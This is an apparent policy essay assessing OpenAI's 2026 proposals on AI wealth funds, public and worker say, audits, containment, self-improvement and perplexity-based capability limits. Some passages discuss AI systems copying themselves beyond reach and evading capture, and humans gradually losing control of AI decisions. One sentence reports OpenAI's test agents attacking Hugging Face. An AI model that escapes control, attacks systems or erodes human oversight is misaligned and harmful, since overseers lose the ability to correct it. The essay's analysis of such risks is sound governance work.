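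Norway's fund receives the state's net income from oil and gas, which comes from taxes, the state's direct share in oil fields, and its dividends from the oil company Equinor. The government may spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, on average, through the national budget, but the fund sends no money directly to citizens. The 3% limit is a guideline that most parties accept, and Parliament could exceed it with an ordinary majority, so it depends largely on political consensus. The fund is also partly protected because the central bank manages it and may invest only abroad, which prevents ministers from using it to rescue a local employer. The Hoover Institution notes that politicians still argue over which companies the fund should exclude and how it should use its votes.

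Alaska's and Norway's funds are both much larger per person than anything OpenAI has discussed. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per person. The United States would need a fund of about $41 trillion to match Alaska's per person.

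Alaska and Norway had an established claim to their oil before anyone pumped it, but the United States has no such claim to OpenAI's shares. Sanders's bill says that AI is a public resource because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. This may be a good moral argument for sharing the proceeds, but it doesn't give the Treasury legal ownership of any shares. The fund would still have to get them through a donation, a contract or a law.

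### The windfall clause

The contract has been discussed the longest. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The amount owed depends on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

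| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in the bracket | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.1 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464.0 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $488 billion, or roughly $49 for each of the 10 billion people who may be alive by then. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the 20% rate would start at annual profits of about $1.2 trillion, more than any company has ever earned. Like a corporate income tax, the clause would raise nothing from a developer that spent all its revenue on data centres, however valuable its shares became. A fund that held shares could raise money by selling them before the company made a profit. But the clause could pay people in every country, while OpenAI's fund is only for one country's citizens.

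The legal argument is mainly about whether directors may sign, since they must act in the company's interest and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts give managers wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when nobody knew what the options would be worth. They eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million earlier in 2005.

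If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the windfall, they calculate, the clause would have cost it about $650 million in expectation, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Discounting from 2060 at exactly the 10% rate they name gives closer to $1 billion, but the argument survives that.)

This is a fairly good argument for an early promise, but it weakens with time. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion already expect very large profits, so directors who signed such a promise now would be giving away something already worth a lot of money.

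It also doesn't establish that a court would make the company pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and creative accounting, and leave the design of monitoring and enforcement to later work. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, although they sometimes make exceptions for charitable pledges. Developers could meet this requirement by exchanging promises with each other. Somebody independent would still need the right to sue, because otherwise the signatories could release each other from the contract when the money fell due.

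### Who could compel payment

| Way of seeding the fund | Who sets the amount | Who can compel payment | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, as in OpenAI's talks | The company | Nobody, until it signs a binding agreement or hands over the shares | The company changes its mind or attaches conditions |
| Contract, as in the windfall clause | The companies that sign | Anyone the contract entitles to sue | Companies refuse to sign, or move profits out of reach |
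| Tax or compulsory share issue, as in Sanders's bill | Congress | The Treasury, with penalties and the courts behind it | Congress doesn't pass it, or a court strikes it down |

A gift of shares is secure once the fund owns them, so OpenAI could carry out its own part of the proposal much faster than Congress could pass Sanders's. But only a law could force its competitors to contribute.

Such a law would face a serious legal challenge. *Wind of Change*, a commentary on the bill, argues that a forced transfer of half a company violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, and courts seldom treat taxes as takings. But this tax would make the government a co-owner with board seats, which is unusual enough that nobody can be confident how courts would rule. Requiring companies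 to issue fewer shares, without voting rights, would look more like an ordinary tax.

Governments can also buy shares like any other investor. EnterpriseAM's *Alpha Dhabi recycles its SpaceX and Anthropic gains* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in two of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2026 and was in talks to join OpenAI's next one. Buying shares means governments don't have to force companies to hand them over or rely on donations, but the public pays full price and gains only if the shares keep rising.

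### If the share prices fall

A fund that holds AI shares can pay out only their market value, which changes quickly. In late October EnterpriseAM reported that investors had cut their expected valuation for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. A 5% stake would have lost $25 billion on paper before trading began. Prospect questions AI share prices altogether because Nvidia invests in the developers that buy its chips, making it hard to tell how much of the boom reflects real demand.

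Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, but this is only partly true. The public would have paid nothing for its shares and would owe nothing if they became worthless. As half-owner, though, it would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and families might by then rely on the payments.

Averaging the fund's value over several years would make payouts fall more gradually after a crash. If share prices fell by 40% and stayed there, a payout based on the average of five yearly values would drop by only 8% in the first year. Sanders's bill averages the monthly values within a single year, so its payout would fall by nearly 40% within about a year.

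A better reply is that the fund works partly as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but fewer people will have lost their jobs to it. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, its owners should be making a lot of money just when people most need the payments. This insurance may fail if the profits go to companies the fund doesn't own. Competition could also push the price of AI so low that customers get most of the benefit and developers earn little, which wouldn't help somebody whose only stake in AI was the fund. Holding shares in the firms that use AI, as OpenAI suggests, protects against some of this.

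### If the owner is also the regulator

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI whether or not companies used it responsibly. The essay cites Norway's stakes in oil companies as a warning. The Decoder adds that a bailout becomes more likely once the government owns part of a company. Tom's Hardware noted that news of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, which shows how a conflict of interest could arise. If another such delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $7 billion and a 50% stake would lose $70 billion.

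The worry about a conflict of interest seems exaggerated for a small stake, because the government already profits when companies do. The Treasury takes $21 of every $100 in taxable corporate profit, and a fund with a 5% stake would be entitled to about $4 of the rest. With a 50% stake, the fund's share would be nearly $40, so the government would have more to gain from ownership than from tax. Voters would also have more at stake. Few would oppose a safety rule to protect $8 a year, but many might if it threatened $1,000, so the conflict gets worse as the fund becomes more useful to them.

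Sanders's bill addresses this by giving the commissioners goals other than profit, including public safety and worker welfare. The directors they appoint could put these goals ahead of a company's financial interests without being liable. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies and requires the commission to publish its votes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, objects that the bill would give competing companies a common shareholder. The bill prohibits votes that coordinate the conduct of competitors, but a fund that owned half of every developer would still have little to gain from a race between them. Sanders may see that as an advantage, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

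These safeguards apply to the commission, but Congress would write the safety rules and decide how to spend the payout. Norway avoids much of this problem by investing abroad, in companies that its parliament doesn't regulate. An American fund meant to share the gains of American AI developers can't do that, but it could accept non-voting shares. It could also hold a broad range of companies, so that no single safety decision would affect the payout much.

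## What say would workers and the public have?

A share in an AI company can bring people money without giving them any influence over what the company builds, particularly if the share carries no vote. OpenAI also wants people to have a say, which can mean four different things. A company can ask for opinions on its policy ideas, as OpenAI did with its April paper. It can let people help decide how its models behave, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried. Workers can influence how their employer uses AI, which is one of the April paper's proposals. And the public can decide how capable AI is allowed to become, which Altman says it will soon have to do. So far the two developers have mostly asked for opinions and run surveys about model behaviour, which let them keep control of every decision.

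### OpenAI's consultation on its own ideas

OpenAI received about 400 responses to the April paper through an email inbox, which it had closed by 9 June, about nine weeks after opening it. Its update that day gave the number of responses but didn't describe who wrote them or what they asked for. The company had also promised discussions at a new workshop in Washington from May.

*OpenAI Industrial Policy Outreach* (Kim, 2026) is a public log of the process. Kim emailed OpenAI questions about it on 13 April. By 21 May he had received no reply and could find no agenda, participant list or selection criteria for the workshop. One unanswered email is weak evidence, and the log ends before the June update. The clearest result of the consultation so far is the 14 research projects that OpenAI funded in August. These may well improve the proposals, but the people who wrote in can't learn from them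 whether their comments changed anything.

American government agencies have to follow a stricter procedure. Before an agency issues most regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish its proposal and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Commenters don't decide the outcome, but the agency has to give reasons for its decision, and a court can review those reasons and overturn the regulation if the agency ignored a significant objection. OpenAI could adopt part of this procedure without any new law by publishing the responses it receives and answering the main ones.

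### Public input on how models behave

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but said they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run three sizeable experiments.

| Experiment | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, and the participants they recruited | Each team received $100,000 to test a way of collecting public views on AI | Prototypes, and a small team at OpenAI to continue the work |
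| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | An experimental model trained on the rules |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings | Changes to OpenAI's written rules for its models |

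OpenAI said in advance that the 2023 grant projects would not bind it. Several teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer that wanted to follow public opinion would have to keep asking.

Anthropic's experiment went further by using the public's rules to train a model. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to collect 1,127 proposed rules and more than 38,000 votes on them. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers then trained one small model on each version. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

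This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse. But the researchers decided which proposals to remove, which to merge and how to word the final list. Anthropic also kept its own constitution for the models it sold. In 2024 it added one principle from the public version, about respect for people with disabilities.

In the 2025 survey, participants mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff drafted changes, then adopted some and rejected others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let models write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of mass persuasion. OpenAI published its reasons, so the survey came closer to the agency procedure than the 2026 consultation did. The refusal was probably sensible, since a thousand people can approve something dangerous.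 But if the company can overrule participants whenever it thinks they are wrong, they are only advising it, and the democratic decision that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023 hasn't happened.

The April paper also called for structured public input, so that engineers and executives would not define a model's values "behind closed doors". Salvaggio objects that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow" but instead asks governments to require it of the whole industry. OpenAI had already tried something similar with the 2025 survey, which partly answers his objection. But it could still do much more on its own, such as promising to run the survey every year and to let outsiders choose the questions.

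### A voice at work

OpenAI wants workers to have "a formal way to collaborate with management" on AI, according to the passage quoted in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*. The proposal would prioritize uses that remove dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks, and limit uses that intensify workloads or make pay and schedules less fair. The passage has no rule for when workers and managers disagree.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects that this describes what a union achieves without mentioning collective bargaining, which is how unions achieve it. The essay adds that people mostly fear losing work they value and do well, and a right to hand over tedious tasks doesn't address that fear. Both objections seem right. A customer-service agent may be glad to let AI do her paperwork and still have no say over whether it replaces her.

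American law also makes the proposal harder to carry out. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation, and the federal labour board has applied this to committees that managers set up to discuss working conditions with staff. A non-union employer that creates a formal AI committee could therefore break the law, depending on what the committee does. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* concludes that most workers find it "exceedingly difficult" to bargain over AI at all. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* recommends that unions organise where exposure to AI is highest and union membership is lowest. It also supports standards covering whole sectors.

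Strong unions have already won enforceable terms on AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and its contract now bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI researchers need to hear more from workers and unions* cites this contract and a December 2023 partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, under which workers give input to Microsoft's AI developers. The partnership lets workers share their views, but the writers' contract can be enforced through arbitration.

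German workers can get enforceable terms without a strike. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* explains that employees in a German workplace can elect a works council, which negotiates agreements with the employer on matters such as scheduling, variable pay and performance monitoring. On some of these matters the council has a right of codetermination, meaning the employer can't act without its agreement. The Works Constitution Act gives it this right over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes a lot of workplace AI because the software records what its users do.

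Suppose a German bank wants to use AI to score its call-centre staff, and the works council will agree only if managers never use the scores to dismiss anyone. The bank has to accept the condition, negotiate another one or go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. If the bank starts scoring people before there is an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

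Codetermination has gaps, though. In January 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court refused, largely because the staff used private accounts, which the employer couldn't use to monitor them. A works council can negotiate over job cuts and usually obtain compensation for the people dismissed, but it can't veto the cuts. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. A country that copied the German system would give workers most of what OpenAI's paper describes, but employers could still replace them.

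### How much smarter than people?

On 30 November Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". He called this "a very deep question" and his proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (full post in NDTV Profit, 2026). The essay OpenAI published the same day also leaves the answer to "society", without naming an institution, a procedure or a date.

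Polls give some idea of what Americans would say. AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed, and 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

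The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Reuters/Ipsos also asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. The question made people choose, and few would reject "safely and responsibly". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government could satisfy both wishes only if China slowed down too or was already far enough behind.

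Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The more concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the following summer and has hardly changed since, so the events of 2026 don't seem to have made people much more worried by this measure. But the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years grew from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

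The question closest to Altman's comes from a 2023 YouGov survey commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters in the survey said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. This shows that many voters disliked the idea of superintelligence, but not what they would think of OpenAI's current proposal for a limit that rises as safeguards improve.

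Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of registered voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Yet in a CBS News (2026) poll the following May, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power". Many also lack confidence in government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought it had done "too little" to regulate AI, but 63% of voters in another survey, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

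### Which body could decide?

Congress is the most obvious candidate, because it can pass a law that applies to every American developer, although the president can veto it. Members of Congress are poorly placed to choose a technical threshold, so they would probably decide how much risk the country should accept and leave the measurements to an agency. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to become the main federal institution for frontier safety. To enforce any limit, the centre would first need the legal power to stop a developer.

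The United States has no national referendum. Californians can pass state laws by popular vote, and several leading developers are headquartered there, so a state ballot measure could in principle set a limit with very wide effects. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. If "society" means the people around the world whom OpenAI's leaders wrote about in 2023, neither Congress nor California can represent it, and a legitimate decision would need an international agreement.

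A citizens' assembly could help with questions that depend on values. Organisers choose members by lot, roughly as courts choose a jury, and the members hear from experts and deliberate for several days or weekends before making recommendations. They could consider questions that need more thought than most people can give in a phone poll, such as whether a developer should ever build a system whose work no human can check, and what benefits would justify it.

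An assembly has little power unless somebody has to act on its conclusions. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French assembly on climate policy "without filter". He then rejected three outright, the government weakened others, and the 150 members had no legal remedy. The German-speaking community of Belgium wrote its assemblies into law the same year. Its parliament has to debate their recommendations and give reasons when it rejects one.

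Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a binding vote. In 2017, the assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country liberalise its abortion law. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the necessary change to the constitution.

### Does consultation replace power or prepare for it?

Kim warns that a consultation like OpenAI's can make many people feel they are participating while actual influence stays with a few. The Irish trade union Fórsa makes a similar complaint in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?* It says OpenAI offers a social contract "written by and for capital", in which citizens receive benefits but workers have no power to shape the outcome. On this view, consultation can do harm, because a company that has visibly listened may face less pressure to accept rules it didn't choose.

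OpenAI wrote in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI is right about who has the authority. Nobody elected the thousand people in a company's survey, and voters can't remove them. A developer that followed its survey against the wishes of a legislature would make the process less democratic.

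But the answer also commits OpenAI to accept what legislatures decide, and its record of doing so is mixed. Salvaggio recalls that it opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that included outside audits and incident reports much like those in the April paper. After the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. The company may have preferred federal rules or disliked the details, and the governor was an elected official too. Its later support for state safety laws also deserves credit. Still, OpenAI can send lobbyists to a governor and most of the people who wrote to its inbox can't, so leaving decisions to elected politicians doesn't give the public and the company equal influence.

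OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will need to work with governments and international agencies on serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". But working with a government is different from waiting for its permission. If developers may keep going until society decides otherwise, the choice remains theirs until it does. A law could reverse this by barring any model above a set level until an elected body has voted to allow it. OpenAI could also commit now to holding its own models to that rule, although it would fall behind any competitor that didn't do the same.

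## What safety requirements and capability limits does OpenAI propose?

In April 2026, most of OpenAI's safety proposals concerned models that a company had released or was about to release. By the end of November, it wanted all developers to stop training a model at agreed levels of capability and continue only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. This is much more demanding, but OpenAI hasn't said where the first level should be or who would enforce the requirement.

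### Audits, provenance and containment

The April paper proposes audits before and after release. OpenAI would eventually require them, but only for "a narrow set of highly capable models" that pose national security risks. In the meantime, it wants to develop standards and encourage a network of auditors. This order makes sense, since a law requiring audits achieves little if nobody is qualified to do them. But OpenAI gave no date or test for making them compulsory. An audit before release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they carried it out.

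OpenAI published a fuller plan for federal oversight in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan's outside evaluator can't block a release. Policymakers would also have to create much of what the plan depends on, including institutions able to assess models and definitions of the thresholds.

The April paper's provenance tools, which OpenAI calls an "AI trust stack", would let people check what an AI system produced or did and who is accountable for it, without giving up their privacy. For example, a bank that receives a payment order from an AI agent could check which customer authorised it. This would help against fraud, but only when the people running the agent cooperate. Someone who steals a model and runs it on her own computers has no reason to label its output.

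According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI wants the US government to develop containment playbooks for worse cases, when a dangerous system is already loose. *Deployment corrections* (2023) had already addressed part of this problem with a framework for responding when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, for example by restricting what users can do with it or shutting it down. Those responses work while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. If anybody can download the model, or if it has copied itself elsewhere, the developer can't switch off every copy.

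A playbook for that situation would require help from data centres, internet providers and the operators of whatever the system was attacking. OpenAI's summary doesn't name anyone with the authority to make them help. Even with that authority, containment would be a poor defence against superintelligence, because a system that outperforms the smartest humans would probably also be better than them at avoiding capture. The playbooks seem most useful for weaker systems, which could still do a lot of damage.

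### Self-improvement without people

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, deals with an earlier stage, when AI systems help to develop their successors. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It said the decision should also depend on "informed democratic choices". It warned that people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understood, and so lose "practical control over AI development", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*.

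Much depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In the same document, OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research agents already did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, although they seldom did high-level planning. If agents eventually proposed, ran and assessed every experiment and a manager approved a weekly summary of the results, the research would not be fully autonomous, but the manager might understand very little of what she approved. A useful rule would have to require testing whether reviewers can find mistakes in the work, since requiring a human signature would change almost nothing.

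OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely. It wants companies to be required to disclose their progress towards it, and has started publishing its own data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the September document also calls for shared measurements of this progress and for rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. These measures could address the problem of the Friday summary, but OpenAI hasn't specified what would trigger a review or what should happen to the research during one.

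According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the new standards would not automatically create licensing, compulsory review before release or required approval. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. But OpenAI's *AI policy window*, also from September, urged Congress to pass safety requirements before it adjourned, and to apply them only to the few laboratories developing the most capable systems. According to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought companies' voluntary frameworks might have to become widely mandated standards, with a role for outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

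These positions are compatible, because a law can require developers to test their models and publish the results without requiring them to get permission. But such a law couldn't stop a developer whose results were alarming.

### Could perfectly aligned AI be beyond control?

In the essay of 30 November, OpenAI's first principle is an adjustable limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

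In November 2025, OpenAI took a less strict position, that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. A developer that solved alignment, so that its system reliably had the goals people wanted, would have met much of that condition. The 2026 limit would apply even to such a developer, because OpenAI now argues that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is.

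Suppose a perfectly aligned system recommends rebuilding a country's power grid in a way that no engineer can follow. Ministers can accept or refuse the plan, but they can't judge it. If the first hundred such plans work well, the ministers will probably stop refusing them. The system has obeyed every order and harmed nobody, yet the ministers no longer decide anything important about the grid. BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Brockman strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. Altman said he didn't want to be a Labrador, which may live very comfortably but has its decisions made by somebody else.

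One objection is that people already control many things they don't understand. An airline passenger chooses where to go without knowing how to fly. And if people value making their own decisions, a perfectly aligned system would share that value, so it would explain the options as well as it could, decline to take over, and stop when asked.

This objection mostly succeeds against OpenAI's wording, unless "aligned" means only that the system follows instructions. But it doesn't defeat the case for a limit. The passenger can rely on other pilots, inspectors and accident records, whereas nobody could check a system that nobody understood. People would have no way of knowing whether such a system was perfectly aligned, and might believe that a badly aligned one was. A limit would protect them from that mistake, which seems a better reason for it than OpenAI's.

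A limit on intelligence wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, though. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubted that AI could remain a "mere tool" under human direction. People may hand over decisions because AI is faster and cheaper, even when it is no smarter than they are. If one bank has an employee check every loan and its competitor lets AI approve them in seconds, the first bank may have to stop checking or lose its customers. Altman acknowledged that preventing a handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure. A limit on intelligence would affect how well people could check the loans, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure to stop checking them.

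### How perplexity works

To measure capability, OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other evaluations that it doesn't name. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

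Here N is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token before processing it.

For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 to the three tokens in a line of code, "return", "total" and a semicolon. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.92, 1.61 and 0.22, which average about 0.92. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a perplexity of 1.

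Developers usually report the average (0.92 in this example) before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Pachocki gave his figures in this form on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, as is standard. The typical probability is 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
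|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Range where he expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

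The test uses OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of the models' training data. The figures measure how well a model predicts one company's software, and would be different for novels or medical records. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress. He acknowledged that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on.

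Perplexity also doesn't fit OpenAI's first principle. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next token since before ChatGPT existed, so by this measure GPT-3.5 was already superhuman, although nobody would call it superintelligent. Perplexity could mark the thresholds in OpenAI's second principle, but it can't measure how far a model's intelligence exceeds a person's. A limit "relative to people" would need tests that both people and models can take.

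### The case for using it

Perplexity measures progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from pretraining and that later training mainly draws them out. Ordinary ability tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, but OpenAI has been able to track perplexity for years.

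Du et al. (2024) provide some independent support for this. They trained models of different sizes and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. The models were much smaller than today's and, unlike rival companies' models, shared the same training text and the same method of splitting it into tokens.

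Developers could also use perplexity as an early warning, by watching it fall during training and stopping before it reaches an agreed figure. They can't test for most dangerous abilities until they have a model that may already have them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objects to rules that require a company to stop once a model has reached a critical level of danger, because by then the dangerous model exists.

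Pachocki worries most that AI will soon get much better at pretraining research. After watching a model scoring about 0.76 resolve one open mathematical problem after another, he thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive just as suddenly, as soon as 2027. Each better model might then help find the next improvement. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. The forecast is uncertain because progress in pretraining depends more on slow, expensive experiments than progress in mathematics does. He admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a regulator can use a perplexity threshold to anticipate when unexpected abilities may appear, but not to predict which ones.

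### Would it work as a legal threshold?

Pachocki himself pointed out several weaknesses that would each cause problems in a law. He noted that developers use different training data and test sets, which makes their scores hard to compare. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models predict the same file of 1,200 characters. One company's tokenizer splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and the other's splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.6. The total loss is 240 in both cases, but if the law set the limit at an average of 0.7, only the second company would have crossed it.

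Dividing the total loss by the length of the text would remove this problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested such a measure, bits per byte, after his company tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that this score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokenizer. Few other competitors will be allowed to see OpenAI's code, so a regulator would need its own dataset. The law would also have to specify the base of the logarithm, since GPT-4's score of 0.91 becomes 1.31 in base 2.

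A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to want a high score on the test, whereas developers now want low ones. The company could leave some kinds of code out of the training data, so that its model did worse on the test while still improving at biology. A broad and secret test set would make this harder, but the regulator would have to replace the set if it leaked and then work out the threshold again.

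Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains that developers make outside pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's main advances in that period came from reasoning and other later training. If a legislature in 2023 had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, most of those advances would probably not have triggered it. Developers at the limit would also have a strong reason to spend more on later training. The law would therefore need a second threshold, based on what the finished model can do. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, but it hasn't named one to use instead.

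The lowest possible loss, or floor, is also unknown. It is above zero because some choices in a text are arbitrary, such as what a programmer names a variable. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.7 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, and 60% if it were 0.66. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a legislature that spaced its thresholds evenly would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

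Eventually the steps might become too small to measure. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, suggests that the most important abilities may lie in a reduction in loss so small that it looks like sampling noise. According to thezvi, OpenAI's test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Ord may be wrong, but a company facing a fine for scoring 0.699 against a limit of 0.7 would raise the point in court.

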